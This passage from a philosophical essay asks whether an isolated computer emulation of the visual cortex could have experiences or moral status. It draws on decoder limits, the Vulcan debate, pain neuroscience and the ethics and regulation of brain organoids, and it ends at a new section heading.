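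A decoder may not reveal what the emulation experiences, because the rules it learned from one kind of brain may fail in another. Suppose V5 in a whole brain fires at 80 spikes a second when a scene moves and at 40 when it is still. A decoder trained on that brain might classify any rate above 60 as motion. If isolation removes some of V5's usual input and halves its activity, a moving scene will produce 40 spikes a second and a still one 20, so the decoder will label every scene as still.

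The researchers could retrain the decoder, since they know which films they showed. It would then draw the line at 30 and work perfectly, but it would detect only which film the emulation had received. Researchers could use the dream decoder to learn about experience only because the two men woke up and said what they had seen. An emulated visual cortex could not give such a report, so nothing would connect the decoder's labels to what the emulation experienced, or show that it experienced anything.

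A whole-brain emulation would help to some extent. Researchers could train a decoder on its visual areas while it described what it saw, then remove the rest of the emulation and supply artificial signals that kept the visual areas in the same states. The decoder would still give the same labels. Those labels would describe what the isolated areas experienced if visual experience depended only on the visual areas, which is what the researchers were trying to find out. Bayne and colleagues doubt that the usual relationships between brain activity and perception hold in atypical brains. They think we might learn that there is something it is like to be a disconnected brain without ever learning what it is like.

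### Whether the activity would still be of red or motion

In a person, activity in parts of V4 accompanies the experience of seeing red. The person also has eyes that respond to long wavelengths, years of experience with red things, and many uses for the colour, such as picking ripe fruit. An isolated emulation may have none of these, and it isn't obvious that the same activity there would be an experience of red.

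Blind people provide the best evidence that an area's activity doesn't have a fixed feel. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007), researchers delivered magnetic pulses all over the occipital cortex, which contains V1. Blindfolded sighted volunteers saw phosphenes, but some people who had been blind from an early age felt touches on their fingers instead. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* reports that blind people felt the pulses in their tongues after training with a device that turns images into patterns on the tongue. Sighted people who had learned to use the device equally well did not. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, conclude that what activity in a cortical area feels like depends on where the area's new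 input comes from.

If they are right, the emulation's experiences could still be visual, because its simulated thalamus sends it signals about light. But their result has another possible explanation. In a blind person who reads Braille, the visual cortex may have strong connections with areas for touch, and a pulse could activate those areas too. The sensation in the fingers might then arise in the touch areas, which the emulation doesn't have.

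A different training study points the other way. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training*, 18 blind people spent three months learning to identify shapes with a touch device. Seven began to see flashes of light that matched the touches. The touches activated the occipital cortex in these seven but in none of the other trainees. Perhaps the cortex's past matters as well as its present input, and a cortex that once processed sight keeps producing visual experiences even when its input comes from touch.

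A model copied from an adult mouse would have connections that the mouse's experience had shaped, although the model itself had never seen anything. A model wired from averages and rules wouldn't reflect any particular animal's experience. If the two happened to have identical connections, though, a functionalist would expect them to have the same experiences, because on that view a history of seeing matters only through its effect on the connections.

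Suppose the researchers swap two sets of wires, so that the thalamus sends the signals for green along the route that used to carry red. When they show the rig a green apple, V4 responds as it used to respond to a red one. People who think present causes determine the content of experience should say that the rig experiences green, while those who think the organisation of the visual areas determines it should say red. A person with swapped wires could tell us that grass had changed colour, but the rig can't report anything, and its activity is the same in every detail whichever answer is correct.

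Motion is a little easier. The map of the visual field already includes how places relate to each other, and movement signals affect how the other areas group a scene, so something in the rig uses them, if only for more visual processing. But the rig would have no directions relative to a body. A blind volunteer's phosphene moves with their eyes, so it can be up and to the left of them. Since the rig has no body, a spot in its visual field could only be up and to the left of another spot.

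### Whose experience it would be

There might then be nobody to have the experience. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, in *Learning to be conscious*, quote the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who thought it absurd that a pain could "rove about the world without a bearer". In their demanding account of a bearer, an experience occurs only in a system that has learned to know that it has certain states and to care about some of them more than others.

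On this account, an isolated visual cortex would have no experiences, because it doesn't represent its own states in this way and has no preferences. This conclusion depends on the higher-order part of the account, which Lamme rejects. Frege's remark requires only that an experience have a bearer, which could be the visual cortex itself. The cortex would then have the experience without any idea that it was a separate thing, or that it was anything at all.

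Living cortex raises a related problem of how to count subjects. Bayne and colleagues ask whether a child's isolated hemisphere, if it were conscious after a hemispherotomy, would be a second subject, with interests that might differ from those of the child who talks, or whether the child would have two separate streams of experience. Counting is simpler for the emulation because it shares no body with a talking subject, though different parts of the visual cortex might each have their own experiences, which makes counting harder.

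The neuroscientist Semir Zeki thinks something like this happens in ordinary brains. He argues that separate visual areas each generate their own consciousness, often called a microconsciousness. Times Higher Education's *Diffuse consciousness* reports his main evidence, which is that people perceive colour before orientation and orientation before motion, with motion typically 60 to 80 milliseconds behind colour. Damage to one of these visual systems can also leave the others working.

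Zeki's timings are good evidence that different areas finish processing separately, but weaker evidence for separate consciousnesses, since a single subject could become aware of a ball's colour and, a moment later, of its motion. The people in his experiments must have compared the two somehow, or they couldn't have told him which came first.

An emulation could separate the two views. It could contain only V4 and V5, with no connections between them, and each area could receive its own signals from a film of a red ball rolling across a table. No loop would run through both areas, so nothing could combine the colour with the motion. If the loops inside each area were enough for experience, there would be two subjects, one experiencing red without motion and the other experiencing motion without colour.

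A child after hemispherotomy might be one subject with two streams of experience, since the child has a body and a life that could unite them. Describing the rig the same way wouldn't help, because its two areas share only a film and perhaps a computer, and watching the same film doesn't make two strangers in a cinema one subject.

Adding connections between V4 and V5 changes the count, and different views change it in different directions.

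| What can have an experience | V4 and V5 unconnected | V4 and V5 joined by loops |
|---|---|---|
| Every visual area | 2 subjects | 2 subjects |
| Every system of loops, even if it overlaps with another | 2 subjects | 3 subjects |
| Only the largest connected system of loops | 2 subjects | 1 subject |
| Only a system that knows and cares about its own states | None | None |

The third subject in the second row is V4 and V5 taken together, which exists alongside the two separate areas. On this view, the number of subjects grows quickly as areas are added. If 30 areas all had loops with one another, every group of one or more would count as a subject, and there are 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 such groups, or just over a billion. That is a good reason to prefer a view on which overlapping systems don't all count. The third row gives the most intuitive answer, but it doesn't follow from Lamme's theory,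 and it strangely implies that a researcher could merge two subjects into one by adding the loops and split them again by cutting the loops.

The assumption that V4 and V5 could each have an experience may also be false. If experience requires loops that organise a scene, a single area might organise too little of it to have an experience, in which case the unconnected rig would contain no subjects.

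### Vulcans and what it takes to matter

Nothing so far implies that the emulated cortex could suffer. An experience has valence if it feels good or bad, as pleasure, pain, joy and fear do. Seeing a grey wall seems to have little or no valence. Philosophers disagree about whether an experience without valence matters morally.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake when people decide what to do. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer tied moral status to the capacity for suffering or enjoyment, a position Chalmers calls affective sentientism. The rival position, which he calls consciousness sentientism, is that any being that can have experiences has moral status. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, makes the same distinction in terms of interests, calling the two views narrow and broad sentientism. On the broad view, a being with felt experience has interests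 worth considering, even if it can't feel pleasure or pain.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues against affective sentientism with imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans see, hear, think and act consciously, but never feel anything good or bad. They can still have goals, such as advancing science, because they judge those goals to be important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human.

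Chalmers supports this with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny step from faint feelings to none could remove moral status. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds obviously false.

#### Replies to the Vulcans

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies accepts that destroying a Vulcan for convenience would be monstrous but doesn't think this shows that Vulcans have moral status. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, Smithies points out, and people can have strong reasons to protect a thing that has no welfare of its own. Chalmers replies that we can imagine a Vulcan whose death affects nobody else, and that killing it would still be about as bad as killing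 a human.

Smithies also has a positive argument, based on the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must connect with something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Smithies thinks only a being that can feel pleasure or displeasure can find things attractive in the relevant sense. Chalmers doubts the principle, and he thinks a Vulcan's judgement that science is important gives it a perfectly good reason to pursue science.

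Luke Roelofs offers a compromise, motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. Vulcans qualify because of their goals. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd goes further. He thinks Vulcans give us reason to accept that any kind of experience can matter, and that the best explanations of why it matters may imply that beings without experiences can matter too. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer argues that consciousness is probably not morally significant at all. If so, even proof that an emulated visual cortex had experiences would have no bearing on how we should treat it.

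#### Why an isolated visual cortex is not a Vulcan

Chalmers's examples are persuasive largely because Vulcans have plans and careers. An emulated visual cortex has neither, and it can't think, so someone could agree with everything he says about Vulcans and still give the emulation no moral status.

A better comparison is Smithies's Blob, an imaginary creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It sees things and has simple thoughts about them, but it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies can't see how anyone could benefit or harm it. Moving a red object closer or taking it away, for example, wouldn't make the Blob's life better or worse. Chalmers, discussing the case, describes an even simpler blob that has only occasional experiences of brightness. The emulation falls between the two, with richer vision than Chalmers's blob but none of the thoughts of Smithies's.

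Chalmers is sure that the capacity for good or bad feelings is enough for moral status, and fairly sure that conscious thought is enough. He is only "somewhat inclined" to say the same of sensory experience, and then only for partial moral status, which means mattering to some extent but less than a human does. His reason is that any experience might put a being in touch with something and so give it a small amount of meaning. This is a weak answer to Smithies's challenge to say what could go well or badly for the Blob.

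One possible answer is that having experiences is itself good for whatever has them, so switching off the emulation would deprive it of something. Smithies tests this idea with a creature whose only experience is a mild ache. Suppose having any experience is worth 2 units to a being, and the ache makes it 1 unit worse off. The creature would then be 1 unit better off than if it had no experiences, which is hard to believe when its whole life consists of aching. Smithies allows that experience may have another sort of value, as a great painting does, without being good for the one who has it. In that case, deleting the emulation might be a loss without harming anyone.

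*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests another way an indifferent being could matter. A Vulcan's life may contain nothing good or bad, but that could itself be a misfortune for the Vulcan, and we might have strong reasons to give it feelings if we could. The suggestion is attractive for a being with a mind and a life that feelings could improve. For an emulated visual cortex, it would mean that researchers owed the emulation an emotional system. But attaching one seems more like creating a new kind of subject than helping an existing one.

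Affective sentientism therefore implies that an emulated visual cortex has no moral status if its experiences have no valence. Consciousness sentientism implies that it has some, though even that view's best-known defender has doubts about this case. The disagreement may matter little in practice for conscious animals. Chalmers thinks that feelings are one of the oldest forms of consciousness and that any animal with experiences probably has feelings too. Partial emulation is unusual because researchers could emulate the visual part of an animal's brain without the parts that produce feelings.

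### Which areas make pain unpleasant

An emulation of another sensory area might be more worrying. The somatosensory cortex handles touch and helps represent where an injury is and how strong it feels. Suppose researchers emulated this area and sent it the signals a burned hand would produce. The emulation might suffer if pain's unpleasantness arises in the somatosensory cortex. Otherwise, it might register a strong, hot sensation in a certain place and be no worse off for it.

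*Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* notes that research on pain has had little influence on theories of consciousness. Lamme built his theory around vision, and organising a scene doesn't seem to be what makes a sensation unpleasant. But pain researchers have found several ways to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its other features.

In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues had hypnotized volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water while suggesting to them that the feeling was becoming more or less unpleasant. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, rose and fell with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not. Two years later, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the somatosensory areas on one side. When they aimed a painful laser at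 the affected hand, he couldn't say what the sensation was or exactly where it was, but he found it unpleasant and wanted it to stop.

Together these results suggest that the somatosensory cortex is not what makes pain feel bad. Its activity doesn't track how unpleasant pain is, and people can find pain unpleasant without that cortex. The results make an unpleasant experience in an isolated somatosensory cortex less likely, but they don't rule it out.

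The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, is a better candidate. In 2019, Gregory Corder and colleagues silenced a group of amygdala neurons that had become active when mice were in pain. The mice still pulled their paws away from painful stimuli, but they spent less time tending the paw and trying to escape. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, is another candidate. Some people with damage to the insula say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them.

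No single area seems to be essential for pain to feel bad, however. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported on a man who still found pain unpleasant despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of his brain. Either a small amount of surviving tissue was enough, or other structures, perhaps in the brainstem, can make pain feel bad without these areas. If the brainstem can, we would have reason to worry more about an emulation that includes a brainstem to keep its cortex awake, and less about one that has an amygdala but no brainstem.

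### Three emulations compared

Researchers might also connect an emulated sensory cortex to an emulated insula or amygdala, for example to study fear. The sensory cortex would then no longer be isolated, because the amygdala would use its signals. Cohen and Dennett counted becoming tense at the sight of red as one use of colour information, so even they might consider this combined system a slightly better candidate for experience than a visual cortex alone. It is also the most likely of the three to have experiences that feel good or bad.

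The chance that an emulation has experiences with valence is the chance that it has any experience, multiplied by the chance that its experience has valence if it has any. The figures below are invented to show how much the choice between the two moral views matters.

| Emulation | Chance of any experience | Chance of valence, if there is experience | Chance of experience with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
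| Visual cortex shown photographs | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Somatosensory cortex sent injury signals | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Somatosensory cortex joined to insula and amygdala, sent injury signals | 25% | 40% | 10% |

The three rigs are nearly equal in the second column, which is the relevant one for a consciousness sentientist who thinks any experience is enough for moral status. An affective sentientist would use the last column, where the joined rig is 25 times as likely to have moral status as the visual cortex. Chalmers would care about both columns, since he thinks a being can matter without suffering but that suffering makes a great difference to how well its life goes.

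The figure for the visual cortex is 2 percent rather than zero because nobody knows whether valence requires a separate system. For example, a glaring light is unpleasant to look at. The unpleasantness probably depends on areas outside the visual cortex, but no one has shown that it does.

The way builders replace the joined rig's missing inputs creates a further problem. The insula normally receives signals about the state of the body, including pain, nausea and breathlessness. If builders replaced those signals with random spikes, the model insula might process some of them as it would signals from an injured or sick body, even when the researchers had sent the rig no injury signals.

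## What the debate over brain organoids shows

Scientists already grow brain organoids from stem cells. These three-dimensional tissues resemble parts of a developing brain and, like an isolated emulation of the visual cortex, may have neither senses nor a body. Researchers use them to study brain development and disease, and to test drugs. Some philosophers and neuroscientists worry that organoids could have experiences. We can ask whether their arguments, and their critics' replies, also apply to an isolated emulation.

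### What organoids can do

To grow a brain organoid, researchers put stem cells in conditions that turn them into neural tissue, and the cells then organise themselves. A guided organoid models one region, such as the cerebral cortex, while an unguided one forms several regions unpredictably. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, note that a region may develop twice in an unguided organoid, or not at all.

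A typical organoid is about the size of a lentil and contains several million cells, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026). The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that organoids have up to one or two million neurons, a number comparable to that in a bee's brain. Organoids can't grow much larger because they have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients soak in only a few millimetres, and the cells in the middle die. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) lists immaturity and inconsistency as the other main limitations.

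Scientists have kept some organoids alive for five years. Most organoids in use resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, although a few older ones have acquired some features of a newborn's brain. Organoid neurons fire in coordinated patterns. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues recorded quiet periods interrupted by large, synchronised waves, a pattern also found in preterm infants.

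Researchers can fuse organoids into assembloids, which usually have two to four parts. In one assembloid, stimulating the cortical part made a piece of muscle twitch. In 2025, Kim and colleagues joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from sensory neurons through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex.

Organoids can also respond to artificial input. Liu and colleagues had a robot scan Braille letters, converted each letter into a pattern of electrical pulses, and stimulated organoids with them. A computer program then identified the letter from an organoid's activity about 61 percent of the time, or 83 percent when it combined data from several organoids. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoids from 2017 that grew light-sensitive cells resembling those in the retina.

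Transplantation gives organoids a blood supply and connections to a working nervous system. In 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues put human organoids into mice they had genetically modified to lack much of the cortex and hippocampus, as Lavazza (2026) explains in *When sentience becomes a moving target*. Montojo (2026) reports in *From Principles to Practice* that the tissue grew extensively and connected to the animals' nervous systems.

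### Whether organoids have the loops Lamme describes

None of these results demonstrates the kind of recurrence that Lamme thinks produces a visual experience. The synchronised waves suggest that neurons excite one another, but so do the bursts in isolated slabs of cat cortex. In the touch assembloid, signals pass from one part to the next, like a feedforward sweep. The Braille result does not require loops either, because different pulses could produce different responses even if every signal travelled one way.

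Some assembloids may have the anatomy for loops. Croxford and Bayne cite a 2019 experiment by Xiang and colleagues in which fused thalamic and cortical organoids grew connections in both directions. This complicates the claim in the Asilomar Conference report that organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that consciousness is thought to require in mammals. The claim is fair for a single cortical organoid, but an assembloid might have some of these connections without the organisation they have in an adult brain. Even a working loop with the thalamus, though, would differ from an exchange between V1 and V4.

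Scientists developing "biocomputing" systems create another kind of loop. They record an organoid's activity, process it on a computer and use the result to decide how to stimulate the organoid next. Signals go back and forth, but the computer determines which signals the organoid receives, and nobody has shown that the exchange groups features into objects.

A better test would resemble Lamme's experiments with textured squares. Researchers could join two cortical organoids and send one patch of the first organoid the same pulses every time, while varying the pulses to the surrounding tissue. If the patch's later activity depended on its surroundings, and this effect disappeared when they silenced the second organoid, they would have evidence of useful feedback.

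If any recurrence is enough for experience, many organoids probably qualify already. But if the recurrence must organise what the system perceives, most probably don't, because they receive no sensory input. Organoid tissue transplanted into an animal's brain is a better candidate because it can respond to what the animal senses. However, it is then part of that brain, so it tells us little about isolated tissue.

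### Arguments for caution

Bayne and colleagues include organoids among their possible islands of awareness and find reasons both for and against thinking that they have experiences. An organoid has never interacted with the world, which counts against experience if a brain needs such a history. But it develops as an intact whole, whereas surgeons have to damage a hemisphere to isolate it. An emulation also avoids this damage, since its builders can leave out the rest of the brain without damaging the part they emulate, but they still have to replace the signals that the missing parts would have sent.

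In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) is sceptical about current organoids because they lack a working brainstem. He points out that people agree a brain-dead human isn't sentient. He also sees early warning signs that research could soon create some form of sentience, and favours caution.

The brainstem argument is weaker against an emulation with artificial background activity. In a brain-dead person, nothing replaces the brainstem's arousing signals, so the case doesn't show whether a replacement would be enough. But if the brainstem's activity is itself part of the basis of experience, Birch's argument also rules out experience in the emulation.

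Other philosophers would start taking precautions sooner. Niikawa and colleagues, whom Croxford and Bayne discuss, propose that scientists provisionally assume that current organoids are conscious. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that neuroscientists and philosophers who dismiss the possibility do so prematurely. Anyone who takes precautions with organoids because some theories allow them to be conscious should consider doing the same for the closed-loop rig, which fits Lamme's theory better than any current organoid does. They could consistently refuse only if they had another reason to favour organoids, such as believing that experience requires living cells.

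A common argument from size is less persuasive, because neuron counts alone are weak evidence about whether an organoid or an emulation has experiences. Participants at the Asilomar meeting noted that some complex organoids have more neurons than a honeybee, and that scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. The Fugaku model of the whole mouse cortex has at least four times as many neurons as these organoids. But a bee's neurons belong to a brain that receives input from eyes and controls how a body behaves.

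In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2019), Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argue that scientists can follow the ordinary rules for stem cell research until organoids become phenomenally conscious, but should face restrictions after that. They choose this point because it is the earliest at which an organoid could suffer. The brain has no pain receptors, but they suggest that an organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation.

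I think an emulated visual cortex would be unlikely to suffer when researchers stopped showing it photographs, although the same reasoning suggests that it might. A person who finds darkness distressing has systems for fear, boredom and expectation that the emulation lacks. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* suggests that organoids would have neutral experiences before pleasant or painful ones. The legal consequences of that earlier stage are unclear, because an organoid with only neutral experiences might have no welfare to protect. An emulated visual cortex could remain at this stage indefinitely, because it would not grow an emotional system.

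### Croxford and Bayne's case against organoid consciousness

Tim Bayne helped introduce the idea of islands of awareness, but he and James Croxford argue that an organoid with no sensory input or motor output is not a plausible candidate for one. A recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, and none has general support, so rather than rely on one, they propose two constraints that they think proponents of most theories should accept.

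#### A history of having a body

Under Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint, only a brain that has had a body, and has sensed and acted in the world, has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness. Genes lay down the brain's first connections, and activity from the senses and muscles then strengthens some and removes others. They give the example of people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have permanent difficulty seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults recover normal vision immediately after surgery, even decades later.

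Croxford and Bayne argue that dreams don't refute the constraint. A dreaming brain has experiences while largely cut off from the world, but they point out that every dreamer we know of has had a body for a long time. They compare consciousness to reading. Perhaps a creature that had never encountered text could read, but every reader we know of has had a lot of practice with words.

An emulation has no bodily history of its own, so it fails Croxford and Bayne's constraint if the constraint is read literally. But their main reason for the constraint is that a brain is very unlikely to develop the organisation it needs without feedback from a body. A model copied from an adult mouse already has that organisation, because the mouse spent its life seeing and moving. It is more like someone who develops cataracts as an adult than someone born with them. Croxford and Bayne also allow that a brain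 might remain an island of awareness for a while after losing contact with the world.

The developmental argument is stronger against a model wired from averages and rules than against a more exact copy, because averaging can lose precise arrangements that experience created. Researchers could measure this loss by comparing how well the two organise scenes.

Croxford and Bayne also doubt that part of an organoid could be a genuine visual cortex, however much it resembled one, because it wouldn't have developed in an embodied brain. The same reasoning would apply to an emulation. But on Lamme's functional theory, if the modelled areas do what visual areas do, it shouldn't matter whether we call them a visual cortex.

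#### Something that uses the representations

The other constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. Croxford and Bayne include Lamme among the theorists who accept this, since he thinks experience arises when loops bind representations of separate features into a representation of an object.

They argue that a physical state represents something only if a system treats it as doing so. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't the word unless someone reads it. Similarly, a 3D-printed model of the brain's map of the body wouldn't represent a hand. They think current organoids are very unlikely to use any of their states as representations, and doubt that future ones could learn to do so without input from a body or the world.

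This argument is much weaker against an emulation that receives photographs, because its V4 can use V1's signals as signs of edges. Requiring a representation to guide thought or action would be close to requiring access, which Lamme rejects. Croxford and Bayne themselves say that people who link consciousness to representations should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about disconnected organoids.

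An emulation running on random spikes is a harder case. Its V4 may still respond to a burst in V1 as if it signaled an edge, even though there is no picture. If the emulation's connections were copied from an animal that used such bursts to see, the burst could represent an edge that isn't there, much as a dream does. Croxford and Bayne reject a similar proposal for organoids, partly because they doubt that an organoid would develop the right maps, which a good copy of an adult cortex would have.

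#### When precaution is appropriate

Even if the emulation meets both constraints, it might not meet Croxford and Bayne's standard for precaution, which is a "reasonable suspicion" of consciousness based on assumptions that experts broadly accept. Newborn babies and many animals meet this standard. A theory on which something could be conscious isn't enough, because on some theories thermostats and even quarks could be.

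The case for the emulation assumes that recurrence is sufficient for experience and that a computer can reproduce whatever matters about recurrence. Experts don't broadly accept either assumption, so the emulation probably fails the test. I think the test is too strict in such cases. Suppose someone gives the first assumption a 30 percent chance of being true and the second 40 percent, and treats them as independent. They should then give a 12 percent chance to both being true, which could justify inexpensive precautions. They wouldn't have to protect thermostats too, as long as they thought thermostats were far less likely to have experiences.

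### Whether complexity measures carry over

Bayne and colleagues suggested looking for islands of awareness with the perturbational complexity index and similar measures. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen objected in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a letter to the same journal, that scientists can't calibrate these measures for systems that never report anything, a problem that also applies to isolated hemispheres. Cecconi and colleagues compare applying human thresholds to such systems with using human body temperature to judge a bird's health. A temperature of 40°C is normal for many birds but means a resting person is ill. To find the normal range for birds, we need another way to tell which birds are healthy.

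When researchers stimulated slices of cortex from the back of the brain, the slices scored 0.2 on a version of the index adapted for them. That score would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but Cecconi and colleagues ask whether it shows that the slices are unconscious. They also doubt that one number can capture subjective experience, which may require features such as a first-person perspective. A complex system without a sense that its experiences are its own might be unable to suffer.

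In their reply, *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini say that a marker isn't a definition, since crying is a marker of pain but isn't pain itself. They agree that nobody can directly compare scores from slices with scores from people, because the methods and scales differ, but argue that anyone who thinks animals are conscious also has to extend human markers to other species. They also think that, because organoids have neurons, concerns about what a conscious system is made of can be set aside for them, but not for AI systems running on silicon.

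That last reply doesn't apply to an emulation, which has no biological neurons. The comparison with animals is also weaker, since an animal's behaviour gives us some independent evidence. But an emulation is easier to measure. Researchers could calculate the EEG that its model neurons would produce and apply the human procedure almost exactly. They could also calculate the score for only the visual areas of a whole-brain emulation, to learn how much a system's smaller size lowers it. They still wouldn't know which scores indicated experience in isolated areas.

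In the test rig specifically, background noise could inflate measures that estimate the complexity of spontaneous activity without applying a pulse. Random activity is hard to compress, so a rig whose neurons received strong random spikes could score highly even if the neurons never exchanged signals. The researchers could avoid this by running the emulation twice with the same random spikes and applying a pulse in only one run. Any difference between the runs would then be an effect of the pulse. They can't do this with an organoid because they can't repeat its random activity.

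The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni is more optimistic. She thinks scientists can test organoids for a mind even though organoids can't answer questions (Weiler 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*). The letter's objection doesn't rule this out, but it means a test needs some justification besides its success in people. Bayne and colleagues try to supply one by choosing measures that help explain features of experience, such as its unity and richness. This approach is reasonable, although a system could be unified and complex without having experiences.

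### Organoids and emulations compared

The table compares a cortical organoid in a dish with a well-built emulation of the connected visual areas. No existing emulation is this good.

| Point of comparison | Organoid | Isolated emulation | Stronger claim to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to adult cortex | Mostly like fetal tissue | Adult layers, areas and feedback, in simplified form | Emulation |
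| Developmental history | Grows without senses or a body | Connections based on animals that could see | Emulation, if inherited organisation is enough |
| Biological substrate | Living human neurons | A program | Organoid |
| Arousing input | None, unless researchers supply it | Artificial signals that the builders control | Emulation, if artificial signals are enough |
| Reading every state | Electrodes record only some of the activity | Researchers can record every modelled state | Neither |
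| Copying and pausing | No exact copies or saved states | Exact copies, and runs that stop and resume | Neither |

The organoid's main advantage is that it is alive, which is decisive for anyone who thinks that only living systems can be conscious. It also matters to integrated information theorists, who deny that a program on an ordinary computer would have the experiences of the tissue it models. Croxford and Bayne mention that Christof Koch, a leading advocate of the theory, thinks certain organoids would probably have enough integrated information to suggest consciousness.

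The emulation is ahead of today's organoids on most points that matter to Lamme. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has a 20 percent chance of having experiences if programs can have them at all, while an organoid has a 2 percent chance. The emulation is then the stronger candidate for anyone who thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that programs can have experiences. So someone can seriously doubt that programs can be conscious and still be more concerned about a good emulation than about today's organoids.

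A system that is easy to read has loops that are easier to verify, though this doesn't make it more likely to have experiences. The ease of copying an emulation could also raise the stakes. Scientists have to grow each organoid separately, and no two are identical, but a laboratory could start a thousand more runs of an emulation within minutes. If one run had an experience, the laboratory would perhaps be creating a thousand more subjects.

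### What triggers review of organoid research

In April 2021, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on organoids, transplants of human cells, and chimeras (animals with cells from another species). Heidt covered it in *New report dissects ethics of emerging human brain cell models*. The report analysed the issues known at the time, but it can't provide continuing oversight because the National Academies write such reports only when someone funds them.

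In the United States, local committees decide whether to review a particular experiment. There are separate reviews for research on human participants and on live animals, and some institutions also have committees for stem cell research. A laboratory might need approval to record from the mice whose brains it wanted to model, but running the finished model would involve no participants, animals or stem cells.

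The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) last updated its guidelines in August 2025. *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (ISSCR, 2025) places organoids in a dish in Category 1A, which is exempt from specialised ethical review. The society says there is currently no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify such review. It warns that issues could arise as organoids mature or as researchers assemble them into larger systems, but doesn't specify how mature or large they would have to be. Transplanting human neural cells into an animal's nervous system after birth does require review by an animal research committee with added expertise in stem cells or development.

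The ISSCR's guidelines cover stem cells and embryos, so they don't apply to a computer model. The key revisions the ISSCR lists for the 2025 update all concern embryo models. Some participants at Asilomar doubted that the society had the expertise to deal with sentience.

In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research* (2025), Pașca, Arlotta and 15 colleagues, including Godfrey-Smith and Melloni, called for a continuing international process to follow and guide the field. The month it was published, seventy people, including scientists, ethicists and patient advocates, met at Asilomar in California. Their proposals included comparing organoids with simple animals that appear to be sentient, and watching for sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs that an organoid represents its own internal states. They also wanted to define which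 combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory, but didn't settle on any thresholds.

*Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling in the age of artificial intelligence* (Long and Han, 2026) reports that China has gone further, with national guidelines from 2025 that require researchers to check for consciousness using several kinds of measurement and limit the proportion of human cells in chimeras.

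In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material that scientists create from human cells outside the body, so organoids fall into a legal gap. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics nevertheless considers new legislation premature, because current organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience. It recommends best practice guidance, better records of organoid research and regular reviews of whether a law is needed. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) says organoid research is within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue.

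| Rules or proposals | What triggers review | Isolated emulation covered? |
|---|---|---|
| US local committees | Human participants, live animals or, at some institutions, stem cells | No |
| ISSCR guidelines, 2025 | Transplantation into an animal, but not growing an organoid in a dish | No |
| Asilomar proposals, 2026 | A combination of size, complexity and function, with no thresholds yet | No, although similar criteria could apply |
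| UK Health Research Authority | Involvement of people or their tissue | No |

The local committees can also miss some uses of living neurons. The Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers stimulate neural cultures over the internet for about 1,000 dollars a month, and doesn't require them to disclose what they are doing.

In October 2026, the Nuffield Council announced a new alliance to write the British guidance (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026)). Its members, who include regulators and research organisations, will try to agree on what sentience means for organoids, and will consider organoids combined with computational technologies. The guidance would probably cover an organoid connected to an emulated visual cortex, but not the same emulation running by itself.

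## How research on partial emulations could be run

No organoid guideline or ethics committee currently requires a laboratory to get permission before running an emulated visual cortex. Several researchers have proposed rules for whole-brain emulations, or for AI systems that might be conscious. Applying these rules to an emulation of only one part of a brain takes some interpretation.

### Treating an emulation like its original

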